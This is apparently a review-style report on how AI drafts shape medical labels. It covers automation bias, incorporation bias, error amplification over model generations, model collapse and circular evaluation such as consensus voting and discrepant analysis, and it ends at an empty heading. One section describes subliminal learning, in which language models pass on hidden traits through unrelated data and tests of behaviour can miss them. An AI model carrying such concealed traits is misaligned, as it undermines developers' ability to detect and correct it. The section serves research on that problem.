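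The radiologists still became more accurate with the AI's help. Their accuracy per examination rose from 83.4% to 90.7%, measured against a reference from two consultants who knew why each X-ray had been ordered and could see earlier images. The AI alone reached only 74.8%. Radiologists working alone had marked too many fractures. The AI marked fractures sparingly, which helped to correct this, and false marks fell from an average of 59 per radiologist to 36. All the radiologists did the unaided round first, so practice may also have contributed.

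Because of this caution, the share of individual fractures that the radiologists found fell from 79.9% to 77.1%. They were right 89% of the time when they added a fracture in line with the AI's output, but wrong 46% of the time when they withdrew one that the AI had not marked. A radiologist can inspect a mark and judge whether it shows a fracture, but the absence of a mark may only mean that the AI missed a fracture.

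False marks can also go uncorrected if the reader lacks the experience to reject them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 MRI scans. Half the scans had at least one false AI mark. Each radiologist read every scan with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. The table shows how often they rated the falsely marked places as certainly free of an aneurysm.

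| Readers | Without AI | With false AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year in neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The residents showed clear automation bias, or relying too heavily on an automated system. They also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the false findings with AI, compared with 9 without it. The change among the board-certified radiologists was not statistically significant. With three readers in each group, the exact differences are uncertain. Experience matters because some developers give the first round of editing to junior staff, as in the liver-vessel project described earlier.

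The AI also helped the residents, who found all the true aneurysms with it but only 69% without it. Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm. Many readers in the study assumed that its makers had designed it to miss very little and showed little concern about omissions. That attitude would make them less likely to catch an aneurysm the AI missed.

Drafts also seem to have more influence when the image is unclear. Baltay and colleagues asked 51 high-school students without medical training to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis. In the AI session, each student gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could then revise. A radiologist and two radiology residents had independently graded the images and found 23 too borderline to call. Based on the reported counts, students changed their answers in about 12% of the borderline cases and 7% of the others.

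On the borderline images, 116 of the 142 changes moved towards the label in the public dataset that supplied the model's training labels. AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against that dataset. On the 27 clear images, accuracy measured against the independent panel rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from students adopting the dataset's answers for borderline knees. The panel's own answers were far from certain, as its members agreed little on the five grades of arthritis (kappa 0.18).

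### What drafts improve

Correcting a model's draft can be much faster than tracing by hand. In the skull-base study, one expert took an average of 7.9 minutes to trace a sphenoid sinus by hand and 1.5 minutes to correct a draft, a saving of 81.4% on the same ten scans. For the mastoid, the time fell from 8.3 to 1.1 minutes, or by 86.5%. The mastoid figure is less reliable because it covers only seven scans, and different experts did the manual and assisted work.

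Hering and colleagues found a time saving of about a third for metastases, and reading times for aneurysms fell by about a quarter. These savings let experts label many more images but leave less time to inspect each one. A mastoid mask in the training data typically covered about 56 slices, so a 1.1-minute correction allows little more than a second per slice.

Drafts can also remove variation that has nothing to do with the patient. Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues found that many of the hand-drawn retinal lesions were exactly ten pixels wide, because that was the annotation tool's default brush size. Some of the marks that specialists had made for microaneurysms were dust on the camera lens. A good draft can avoid the errors in lesion width, though a model might also mistake dust for disease.

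The clearest improvement was for metastases smaller than 10 mm, where an error of a few pixels changes the volume considerably. Hering and colleagues found that agreement among the volumes from the three readers and the hand-drawn reference rose from 0.31 with manual masks to 0.77 when the readers corrected the model's drafts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because the comparison included the reference, the readers probably became more accurate as well as more consistent with each other, although the model may have benefited from learning the reference radiologist's style.

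### Why weak review makes a model look better

Reviewed labels can be a misleading test of the model that drafted them, even when the review makes them more accurate. Suppose a model examines 1,000 people, 200 of whom are ill, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It misses 40 ill people and wrongly flags 80 healthy ones. Reviewers who see its answers correct 30% of each kind of error, which is 12 misses and 24 false alarms, and add no errors of their own.

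The edited labels mark 228 people as ill. They include the 160 ill people whom the model found, the 12 whom the reviewers added, and 56 healthy people whose false alarms the reviewers did not correct. The model flagged 216 of these 228, so its measured sensitivity is 94.7%. The labels mark the other 772 people as healthy, and the model did not flag 748 of them, so its measured specificity is 96.9%.

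In general, let c be the share of errors that reviewers fix. TP and TN are the numbers of ill and healthy people whom the model classified correctly, FN is the number of misses and FP is the number of false alarms:

Measured sensitivity = (TP + (1 − c) × FP) / (TP + (1 − c) × FP + c × FN)

Measured specificity = (TN + (1 − c) × FN) / (TN + (1 − c) × FN + c × FP)

| Share of errors fixed | Errors left in the labels | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
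|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 108 | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| 30% | 84 | 94.7% | 96.9% |
| 60% | 48 | 88.9% | 93.9% |
| 100% | 0 | 80.0% | 90.0% |

The fewer errors the reviewers fix, the higher the model scores, because every error they leave in the labels counts as a correct answer. This is incorporation bias, in which the answers used to test a model are partly based on its own output.

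Reviewers may also be better at spotting false alarms than misses. If they fix 60% of the false alarms but only 10% of the misses, the measured sensitivity is 98.0% and the specificity is 94.0%. The model would then appear to miss only 2% of ill people, although it actually misses 20%.

*AI-Generated Annotations Dataset for Diverse Cancer Radiology Collections* (Murugesan, McCrumb and colleagues, 2024) describes such review on a large scale, for masks of organs and tumours in 11 public image collections held by the US National Cancer Institute. To control costs, the team had a radiologist review and correct only about 10% of the masks. An annotation specialist with some medical knowledge corrected the same 10% and only rated the rest.

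For some tasks, the model scored higher when the less expert person corrected it. Its mean Dice score for breast tumours was 0.94 against the specialist's corrections and 0.80 against the radiologist's. For kidney tumours, the scores were 0.96 and 0.88. The pattern reversed for lung tumours on combined PET and CT scans, at 0.92 and 0.97, so expertise does not always lead to more editing. The two reviewers' quality ratings for the lung scans were also not significantly correlated. The specialist's ratings are therefore a poor guide to which of the remaining lung masks a radiologist would have corrected.

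Both reviewers accepted all 34 of the model's prostate masks in the test sample without changes, so its Dice score was 1.00. On three other public collections, which already had prostate outlines, the same model scored between 0.88 and 0.91. Differences in scanners and drawing styles could explain some of that gap, but the 1.00 mainly reflects that the reviewers found the masks acceptable. The model was trained on 439 hand-drawn masks and 1,253 that an earlier version had predicted.

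Review can still expose a bad model. Two radiologists corrected a model's masks of lung nodules, and the model had found only 26% of the nodules in one radiologist's version and 37% in the other's. The radiologists evidently searched for nodules the model had missed. But Murugesan and colleagues acknowledge that their corrected masks are biased towards the model that drafted them, so even these figures may be too high.

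The same problem occurs when people review a language model's labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations in subjective text-labelling tasks, some with a model's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and shifted their labels towards the model's. The model's F1 was much higher when measured against these assisted labels than against labels people made without suggestions.

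How much people correct also depends on what they think of AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked AI labels on tables of emissions data. Those with more negative attitudes to AI changed more labels, including some that were already right, but they were more accurate overall because they left fewer errors in place. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. A model's score against edited labels could therefore depend partly on how much its reviewers trusted AI.

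## How errors persist or grow over successive models

Reviewers who correct a model's drafts leave some of its errors in place, and the next model learns them. If that model then drafts labels for the one after it, it adds new errors to the ones it learned. How far the total rises depends on how many errors people remove in each round and how many each new model adds.

### An illustrative recursion

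The balance can be written as a simple recursion. In each round, people relabel a share a of the examples blind, and reviewers fix a share c of the errors in the rest. The new model reproduces whatever errors remain and adds new ones, n:

Next error = (1 − a)(1 − c) × current error + n

The values here are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong at the start, each new model adds another 2%, people relabel 10% of the examples blind, and reviewers fix 30% of the other errors. Then 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the errors survive each round, and the next error rate is 0.63 × 2% + 2% = 3.3%. The error rate stops rising when people remove as much error as the model adds, which happens at 2%/(1 − 0.63) = 5.4%. If reviewers cannot see the errors, 90% survive each round, and the error rate settles at 2%/0.10 = 20%.

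| Relabelled blind (a) | Fixed by reviewers (c) | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 0% | 30% | 3.4% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 0% | 3.8% | 9.4% | 13.7% | 20% |
| 0% | 0% | 4.0% | 12.0% | 22.0% | No limit below 100% |

Most models will make some errors that reviewers can see and some they can't. If each new model adds 1% of each kind, the visible errors settle at 2.7% and the invisible ones at 10%, so nearly four-fifths of the remaining errors are invisible. An expert who inspected these labels would think they were much more accurate than they are.

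Blind relabelling helps most with errors that reviewers cannot see. In the first calculation, doubling it from 10% to 20% of examples lowers the level of these errors from 20% to 10%. Where reviewers already fix 30% of the errors, the same increase lowers the total only from 5.4% to 4.5%.

The formula assumes that blind labels are always right, but radiologists disagree with one another, so some of their labels must be wrong. It also assumes that each model copies its inherited errors exactly. The total error would be lower if models averaged out some of these errors, and much higher if each model magnified them by a fifth. In that second case, with a = 10% and c = 0, each round would multiply the old error by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and the total would keep growing.

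### False alarms that become labels

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when a model's mistakes change the records it later learns from. In its example, a model wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die. Doctors may then stop trying to cure the patient and give only palliative care. If the patient dies as a result, the hospital records a death, and the wrong prediction looks correct.

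Let y be the outcome without the model's influence, where 1 means death, and let ŷ be the outcome in the record. Adam and colleagues define the recorded label this way:

- ŷ = 1 if y = 1.
- If y = 0 and the model predicts 1, ŷ = 1 with probability p.
- Otherwise, ŷ = 0.

The developer then retrains the model to minimise its average loss against ŷ instead of y. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die in any case, and the model wrongly flags 171 (19%) of the other 900. If p = 1, the hospital records 271 deaths, and the model's false alarms account for 63% of them. If p = 0.5, about 86 of the false alarms become recorded deaths.

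The team simulated this on MIMIC-IV, a set of Boston hospital records, using about 31,000 intensive-care cases with 48 measurements each. They trained models on the years 1996 to 1998, updated them once a year and tested them on the following year's patients. The records were real, but the team overwrote the labels according to the rule. They mostly set p to 1, so every false alarm changed the outcome, as if the model made decisions without a doctor. The simulation shows how such a loop can behave, but it did not use imaging data or measure a loop in a radiology department.

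The model raises an alarm when its predicted probability exceeds a threshold that the developer must choose. The threshold with the best initial F1 gave a false-positive rate of 0.19. A stricter threshold gave a rate of 0.09 and did slightly worse at first, but its average AUC after 2002 was higher because fewer false alarms had entered the labels.

Model capacity, roughly how complicated a pattern a model can fit, mattered when false positives were common. At an initial false-positive rate of 0.1, it made no clear difference. At 0.2, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, the simplest model in the comparison, because it was flexible enough to fit the wrong labels. The same network did better than logistic regression when the labels were clean and there was enough data. Standard techniques that discourage overfitting substantially reduced the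 damage.

The results for p are more encouraging. Adam and colleagues compared a model with a false-positive rate of 0.2 and p = 0.5 to one with a rate of 0.1 and p = 1. Both initially put about the same number of wrong labels into the data, but the first deteriorated much less. A stricter threshold removes only borderline false alarms and keeps the confident ones, while setting p to 0.5 cancels half of all false alarms at random. This suggests that human correction can help more than a stricter threshold, provided that people catch confident mistakes as often as borderline ones, which experts who edit drafts often don't.

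Three automated methods for finding corrupted labels could detect random errors in a set of income data, but they did worse on errors that came from the model itself. On a set of credit records, none of them found the model's errors more often than chance would. This makes sense because a label the model has corrupted agrees with what the model already predicts, so it does not look unusual. The most effective remedy on the intensive-care data was a crude one, leaving out every new patient whom the model had predicted would die.

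The usual measures can also fail to detect the problem. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier simulation that repeatedly updated a logistic regression model on the same kind of records. The model's AUC stayed stable while its false-positive rate kept rising. Its ranking of patients barely changed, but the corrupted labels shifted the point at which it raised an alarm. The false-positive rate rose less when the simulated doctors were more sceptical of the model.

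Correct predictions can also corrupt later labels. If a model identifies a patient in danger and treatment saves that patient, the patient is recorded as a survivor, and the next model may learn that similar patients are safe. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, showed mathematically that repeated updating can lead to scores that predict their own effect or alternate between two values. Adam and colleagues do not count this as error amplification because the original prediction was correct.

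### Medical text without new human data

A model that writes reports can affect later training data more directly, because the next model may be trained on its text. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on 216,307 chest X-ray reports written by radiologists and had it generate the same number of new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on only the generated reports, and repeated the cycle until they had four generations of models trained this way.

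The number of different words in the reports fell from 12,078 to about 200. By the fourth generation, 95% of the reports' impression sections followed a narrow template, and the sample contained no mention of a mass, nodule or fracture. Common findings such as pneumonia and enlarged hearts still appeared.

The way He and colleagues generated the text probably contributed. They used a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often. Suppose a model must choose between "clear" and "nodule", and gives "nodule" a probability of 5%. At this temperature, it will write "nodule" only 1.5% of the time. If the next model learns that rate exactly and writes at the same temperature, the rate falls to 0.2%, and then to 0.02% in the generation after that. He and colleagues also excluded the least likely words, which could remove a rare finding even sooner. The error goes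 in the same direction in each generation, so generating more text does not correct it.

A model's output can get worse even as its vocabulary grows. When the team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a larger model, on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients, the number of different words more than tripled. Most of the growth came from irrelevant text, and terms for the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

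The finding about false reassurance comes from another experiment, with a model that writes reports from X-ray images. Each generation was trained on the same 9,781 real X-rays, paired with reports written by the previous generation. The share of reports that stated no acute findings despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The share of reports that were unique fell from 96.2% to 0.9%, so the last model was repeating a small set of reports across patients. Using real images evidently did not prevent bad text labels from degrading the model.

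The loss of variety is much clearer than the change in any one diagnosis. In one analysis, detection of pneumothorax fell from 82% to 30%. In another, the last model reported pneumothorax in 95% of images while also calling 95% of them normal. The exact rates are less reliable because the team identified diagnoses by searching for keywords, which may have misread phrases such as "no pneumothorax".

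Two doctors also edited 100 generated discharge summaries without knowing which model had written each one. The first model, trained on real summaries, was already far from usable, and the doctors changed an average of 57% of its text. They changed about 88% of the text from the third and fourth models in the chain.

He and colleagues tried three remedies on GPT-2: mixing in real reports, generating more synthetic ones, and filtering the data. Most conditions used 5,000 reports per generation. The filter kept synthetic reports that resembled real ones and favoured real reports that were unusual. The table shows each fourth-generation model's perplexity on real reports, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The starting model, trained only on real reports, had a perplexity of about 5.4.

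| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 211.5 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, filtered | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

Even a quarter of real reports prevented most of the damage on this measure. Adding synthetic reports did not help and may have made things worse, but the difference between the two synthetic-only results is uncertain because the 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209.

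The remedies helped less with the text the models generated. With 25% real reports, the fourth model used only 43 different words, or 93 with the filter, compared with 62 for the model trained on synthetic text alone. Real data therefore seems to have preserved the model's ability to predict normal reports better than its ability to write them. For generated X-rays, using 25% real images left the distortion in patients' ages about as large as before, while using 75% reduced it by about 26%.

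Training on synthetic text alone is far from current practice. Hospitals keep their old reports, doctors go on writing new ones, and someone usually reads an AI draft before signing it. The experiment by He and colleagues corresponds to setting both blind relabelling and correction to zero in the recursion. They acknowledge that contamination in real records may be more gradual. Their experiment is good evidence that rare findings are at risk when nobody corrects the text, but it doesn't show how quickly a working hospital would lose them.

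### Repeated pseudo-labels on scans and photographs

Masks can behave differently from text, because a successor model sometimes draws better masks than the ones it learned from. Weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, relies on the same idea. Two 2021 experiments repeated the process to test how long the improvement would last.

Liu, Desrosiers and colleagues (2021), in *Segmentation with mixed supervision*, trained models to outline the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body, in heart MRI scans. They had full masks for only three training scans and a few labelled pixels for another 15. They used a first model to fill in the missing masks, trained a new model on the result, and repeated this several times, starting each model from random weights.

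The first round raised the Dice score from about 0.7 to 0.74. The results soon stopped improving and then got worse. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models could not correct the errors in their pseudo-labels and accumulated them instead. A model trained on full human masks for all 18 scans scored 0.87, so there was still much room for improvement.

Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Pseudo-mask Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation*, trained a segmentation network on everyday photographs, using masks made from class activation maps. They then replaced the masks with the network's own predictions and trained again. On PASCAL VOC, which has 20 types of object, the first update of the masks raised the mean IoU from 0.667 to 0.685, and a second lowered it to 0.683. On COCO, which has 80 types, the first update already lowered the IoU, from 0.367 to 0.357.

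The results on heart scans and PASCAL VOC therefore both show an early gain followed by a stall or a decline. The difference between random and systematic error can explain this. Suppose the first masks misplace an object's edge by 2 pixels in a consistent direction and by another 6 pixels at random, for a typical error of 6.3 pixels. A network that averages over 100 similar masks reduces the random part to 0.6 pixels. Even if the network adds half a pixel of consistent error of its own, its typical error is 2.6 pixels, much lower than that of its labels.

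Almost no random error is left to remove in the next round, and the systematic error rises to 3 pixels, then to 3.5 in the round after that. The first update helps because it removes more random error than it adds systematic error, but later updates only add systematic error. These numbers are invented, but the pattern also fits the pneumothorax chain described earlier, where the masks improved slightly at each step and remained poor.

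Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation. On scans with full human masks, training pushes the model's errors towards an average of zero, because the right answer is known. On the other scans, nothing keeps the average at zero, so the model can make the same mistake repeatedly and pass it on.

Pseudo-labels also hide the model's uncertainty, much as a majority vote hides disagreement among readers. Liu and colleagues avoided this by training on the model's probabilities, so that its confidence grew more gradually. Combined with guidance from the fully labelled scans, their method reached a Dice score of 0.87 with the same three full masks.

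Updating may have helped with the photographs because there were more than 10,000 training images to average over, compared with 18 heart scans. The number of images cannot be the whole explanation, since COCO has about 82,000. COCO's first masks were probably much worse, and more of their error may have been systematic. In both photo datasets, the team used human-drawn validation masks to decide when to stop updating. A developer with only the model's own masks would not have seen the decline.

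### Model collapse and the value of real data

Generative models that learn from other models' output gradually lose parts of the original data, a general problem researchers call model collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of this research, Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that rare events disappear and the models' behaviour narrows.

Chance alone can cause some of this loss. If a finding appears in one report in 1,000 and a model writes 1,000 reports, each with that same chance of mentioning it, there is a 37% chance that none will. The next model then has no example to learn from. If the developer keeps the original reports in the training set, the finding can't vanish this way.

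*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that several studies have limited collapse by keeping real data in the training set instead of replacing it. Suppose a developer starts with 10,000 real examples and adds 10,000 synthetic ones in each generation. The real share falls to a half, a third and then a quarter, but never to zero. If the synthetic examples replaced the real ones, no real data would remain after the first generation.

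Adam and colleagues found that keeping old data has a similar benefit for labels. When they kept all of it, frequent updates did no more harm than infrequent ones, but when they trained only on a moving window of recent data, frequent updates did considerably more damage because the original clean labels eventually dropped out.

Researchers agree less on how much real data is enough. In an experiment with image generators, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that output remained stable when 90% of the data in each round was fresh and real. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares of human data may not be enough, and that more is needed than earlier work implied. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes earlier results ranging from serious harm caused by a little synthetic data to benefits when developers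 use it carefully.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. A model that has stopped improving may still be usable, whereas the reports in the experiment by He and colleagues became useless. No single percentage of real data can prevent both problems in every kind of model.

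### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these remedies aim at errors that someone could, in principle, find in the data. Cloud and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that does not appear to contain it. They gave a source model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then filtered the output and trained another copy of the same base model on it. The newly trained model named owls as its favourite animal more often.

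Traits also passed between models through code and written reasoning, which makes the finding relevant to training on explanations. Even if an expert checked every step of a model's reasoning and found no mistake, training another model on that reasoning could still pass on a trait.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Nobody could spot such a signal by reading individual examples. The researchers replaced the numbers in the training data with random draws that had the same frequencies as the source model's first numbers. These random sequences transmitted 40% to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so other patterns must matter too.

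Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One model trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without it. The original model's rate was 9%.

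Tang and colleagues later observed the effect while training all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA is not necessary for it. They also found transfer between different models, though it was usually much weaker. When source and successor were the same Pythia model, 97% of successors showed a stronger preference than any control model, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. The risk is therefore highest when a developer trains a model on explanations from another copy of the same model.

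Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B. Only the first model was given text about owls. Each later one was a fresh copy of the base model trained on numbers generated by its predecessor. The first model mentioned owls in every test answer, the next in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%, while the untrained base model never did so in 300 answers. After the initial drop, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate on average.

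Without the system prompt used in training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activations had still shifted in the direction associated with the preference. When the team added that shift to the untouched base model, it mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, again without the system prompt. A test of behaviour can therefore miss a trait that a different prompt would bring out.

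The experiment covered three chains of models, and the team chose two of them because their first models produced plenty of usable data. The trait was also harmless and strong. Even so, the trait declined slowly enough that a developer could not count on a few generations to remove an unwanted trait.

Traits rarely seem to grow from one generation to the next. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that they usually persisted or faded when models trained on their own output. They grew reliably only when the same model kept training through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches it to favour some answers over others. When each cycle restarted from the original model, traits persisted or faded. Restarting does not prevent every kind of damage, however, since the rare findings still disappeared when He and colleagues returned to the original GPT-2 weights in each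 generation.

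## Testing a model against labels it helped to make

To find out whether errors have built up over several models, a developer has to test the latest one against reference answers, but those answers may come from the same chain of models. Statisticians who evaluate medical tests have argued about this kind of circularity since at least the 1990s, and some shortcuts they warn against are now common in AI.

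### When the model has a vote

Drafts that reviewers only partly correct are one source of incorporation bias. A more direct source is a vote on the correct answer.

Suppose seven readers judge a finding by tossing coins, and the majority's answer becomes the reference. Each reader should be right 50% of the time. But for any one reader, the other six split three against three in 20 of 64 possible outcomes, or 31% of cases. That reader's vote then decides the reference answer, so it is scored as correct. In the remaining 69% of cases, the reader matches the reference half the time, so the measured accuracy is 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.5 = 66%.

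Under the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) definition, a reference standard must not take the new test's result into account. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) also advises against comparing a test with any procedure that uses the test's own result, because the comparison will probably overestimate agreement. Evaluators can still combine several imperfect tests into one reference. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, explains that this avoids incorporation bias if the evaluators set the rule for combining the tests in advance and leave out the test under evaluation.

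### A dispute over X-rays of dogs and cats

*Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* (Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues, 2025) tested SignalRAY, a program that more than 2,300 veterinary clinics use, against labels that included the program's own vote. The program and 11 specialist radiologists interpreted X-rays from 50 animals. Each radiologist covered about half of the animals, so each animal had an average of about 5.5 human reports. A finding counted as abnormal if at least half of the observers, including the AI, called it abnormal.

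The AI's accuracy was 0.902, just below the best radiologist's 0.910. It was better than most of the radiologists at recognising normal findings (specificity 0.944) but worse than most at detecting abnormal ones (sensitivity 0.688). Ndiaye and colleagues concluded that the AI performs almost as well as the best radiologist.

In a June commentary in the same journal, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) called the study's method circular because the tool under evaluation helped determine whether its own answers were correct. They also objected that nobody had checked the consensus against surgical findings, tissue samples or the animals' later health.

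With five radiologists and the AI voting, a finding is labeled abnormal if it gets three of the six votes. So if two radiologists see an abnormality and three do not, the AI's vote decides the label, and its answer is correct by definition. With six radiologists, the AI's vote decides whenever they split evenly. Under this rule, removing the AI's vote could only lower its measured sensitivity and specificity on the same findings, or leave them unchanged. The sensitivity of 0.688 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low as a measure of agreement with the radiologists' consensus.

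However, each radiologist also voted on the answers they were scored against. This circularity probably raised everyone's scores, so it does not by itself explain why the AI ranked near the top. It is a stronger objection to the accuracy figures than to the ranking. Scoring each observer against the consensus of the others would have removed the advantage.

An observer who called every finding normal would have been more accurate than the AI on the difficult findings, where the AI's accuracy was claimed to remain high. About 75.4% of the findings in the "high ambiguity" group were normal, so that observer's accuracy would have been 0.754, compared with 0.701 for the AI and 0.741 for the best radiologist. The AI's readings had also helped to determine which findings counted as ambiguous, and Joslyn and colleagues argue that this confuses a difficult case with an observer's mistake.

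Ndiaye and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In their original paper, they defend consensus as a way to use the wisdom of the crowd, but accept that the crowd may be wrong, especially on ambiguous findings. In March, Kneissl (2026) repeated that the AI had matched the best radiologist and did not mention the commentary in *Monitoring and reducing errors in veterinary radiology*, an editorial in the same journal. Kneissl does note the AI's lower sensitivity, but the score of 0.962 given for low-ambiguity findings is the AI's specificity, and the AI's sensitivity on those findings was 0.578.

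### Re-reading only the disagreements

A model can also influence the reference without voting, by determining which labels an expert checks. This happens in discrepant analysis, where evaluators compare a new test with old labels and use an expert or a better test to settle only the cases where the two disagree. They then score the new test against the corrected labels.

Researchers used discrepant analysis to evaluate DNA tests for chlamydia in the 1990s. Their motive was reasonable, because a new test that is better than the old labels will often disagree with them, and every disagreement will count against it even when the test is right. But Hadgu (1996) argued in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, published in *The Lancet*, that the method overestimates sensitivity and specificity even when the test that settles the disagreements is perfect, and that nobody should use it to evaluate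 a diagnostic test.

For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 people are ill, and a model and the old labels each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so each misses 40 ill people and wrongly flags 80 healthy ones. The table compares a model whose errors are independent of the labels' errors with one that shares 30 of the labels' misses and 60 of their false alarms.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
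|---|---|---|
| Ill, both right | 128 | 150 |
| Ill, one right and one wrong | 64 | 20 |
| Ill, both wrong | 8 | 30 |
| Healthy, both right | 648 | 700 |
| Healthy, one right and one wrong | 144 | 40 |
| Healthy, both wrong | 8 | 60 |

If the errors are independent, a perfect expert re-reads 208 cases, 64 of them ill and 144 healthy. The corrected labels then mark 200 people as ill: 128 ill people whom both had flagged, the 64 whom the expert confirmed, and 8 healthy people whom both had wrongly flagged. The model had flagged the 128, half of the 64, and the 8, or 168 of the 200, so its measured sensitivity is 84%. By the same reasoning, its measured specificity is 728/800 = 91%.

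If most errors are shared, the expert re-reads only 60 cases. Under the corrected labels, 150 + 20 + 60 = 230 people are ill. The model flagged 220 of them, so its sensitivity is 95.7%, and its specificity is 750/770 = 97.4%.

| Reference | Sensitivity and specificity, independent errors | Sensitivity and specificity, mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 80%, 90% | 80%, 90% |
| Old labels | 56.7%, 86.3% | 87.5%, 96.1% |
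| Labels after re-reading | 84.0%, 91.0% | 95.7%, 97.4% |

When errors are independent, discrepant analysis works fairly well. It removes 104 of the 120 errors in the old labels and brings the model's score much closer to its true value. When most errors are shared, it removes only 30. The labels are still more accurate than before, but testing the model against them now overestimates its sensitivity by 15.7 percentage points, up from 7.5.

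If the model and the labels rarely disagree, both may be accurate or both may make the same mistakes, and the disagreements alone are not enough to tell which. A successor trained on the old labels is likely to share many of their errors, so this kind of test is especially unsuitable for it.

The FDA gives a smaller example with 220 patients. A new test and an older method agree on 211 of them (95.9%). On the other nine, a reference test shows that the new test was right eight times. If an evaluator changes the older method's results to match the reference test on those nine patients, apparent agreement rises to 219 of 220 (99.5%). The revised results would suggest that the new test has a sensitivity of 45/46 (97.8%), but its true sensitivity is 44/51 (86.3%). The revised figure is too high because the two methods were both wrong on seven of the patients where they agreed.

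This procedure can only raise apparent agreement, because it rechecks only the cases where the model and the old labels disagree. FDA points out that even a coin toss in place of the reference test would raise it. In the example with 1,000 people and independent errors, tossing a coin for each disagreement would raise overall agreement from 79.2% to an average of 89.6%. The perfect expert raises it by the same amount, because the model and the old labels are equally accurate and each is right in half of the disagreements.

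### Checking some of the agreements

If the expert's answers are reliable, re-reading disagreements still shows whether the new test or the old labels are right more often when they conflict. It can also help explain why the two disagree. FDA says that estimating sensitivity and specificity without bias also requires checking at least some of the cases where they agree.

Suppose the expert in the example with mostly shared errors re-reads the 60 disagreements and a random tenth of the 940 agreements. That tenth contains 21 people whom both had flagged and 73 whom both had cleared. On average, the expert will find six false alarms in the first group and three missed illnesses in the second. Multiplying by ten gives 60 shared false alarms and 30 shared misses, and the model's estimated sensitivity and specificity return to 80% and 90%.

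A sample of this size can show that the problem exists but can't measure it precisely. Three missed illnesses among 73 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 12%. Even if every other count were exact, the model's sensitivity could be anywhere from roughly 63% to 91%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe several versions of discrepant analysis that sample agreements, and say researchers still need to establish whether these remove enough of the bias.

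Some evaluators still use the original method. A 2019 review of chlamydia and gonorrhoea tests, *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, warns that studies of vaginal swabs may have overestimated accuracy because they used this method. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a 2023 evaluation of a test for infections in joint fluid, sets a better example. The evaluators investigated disagreements with additional laboratory tests and reported the results, but did not use those results to recalculate the test's performance.

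### GPT-5.4 and the CT-RATE labels

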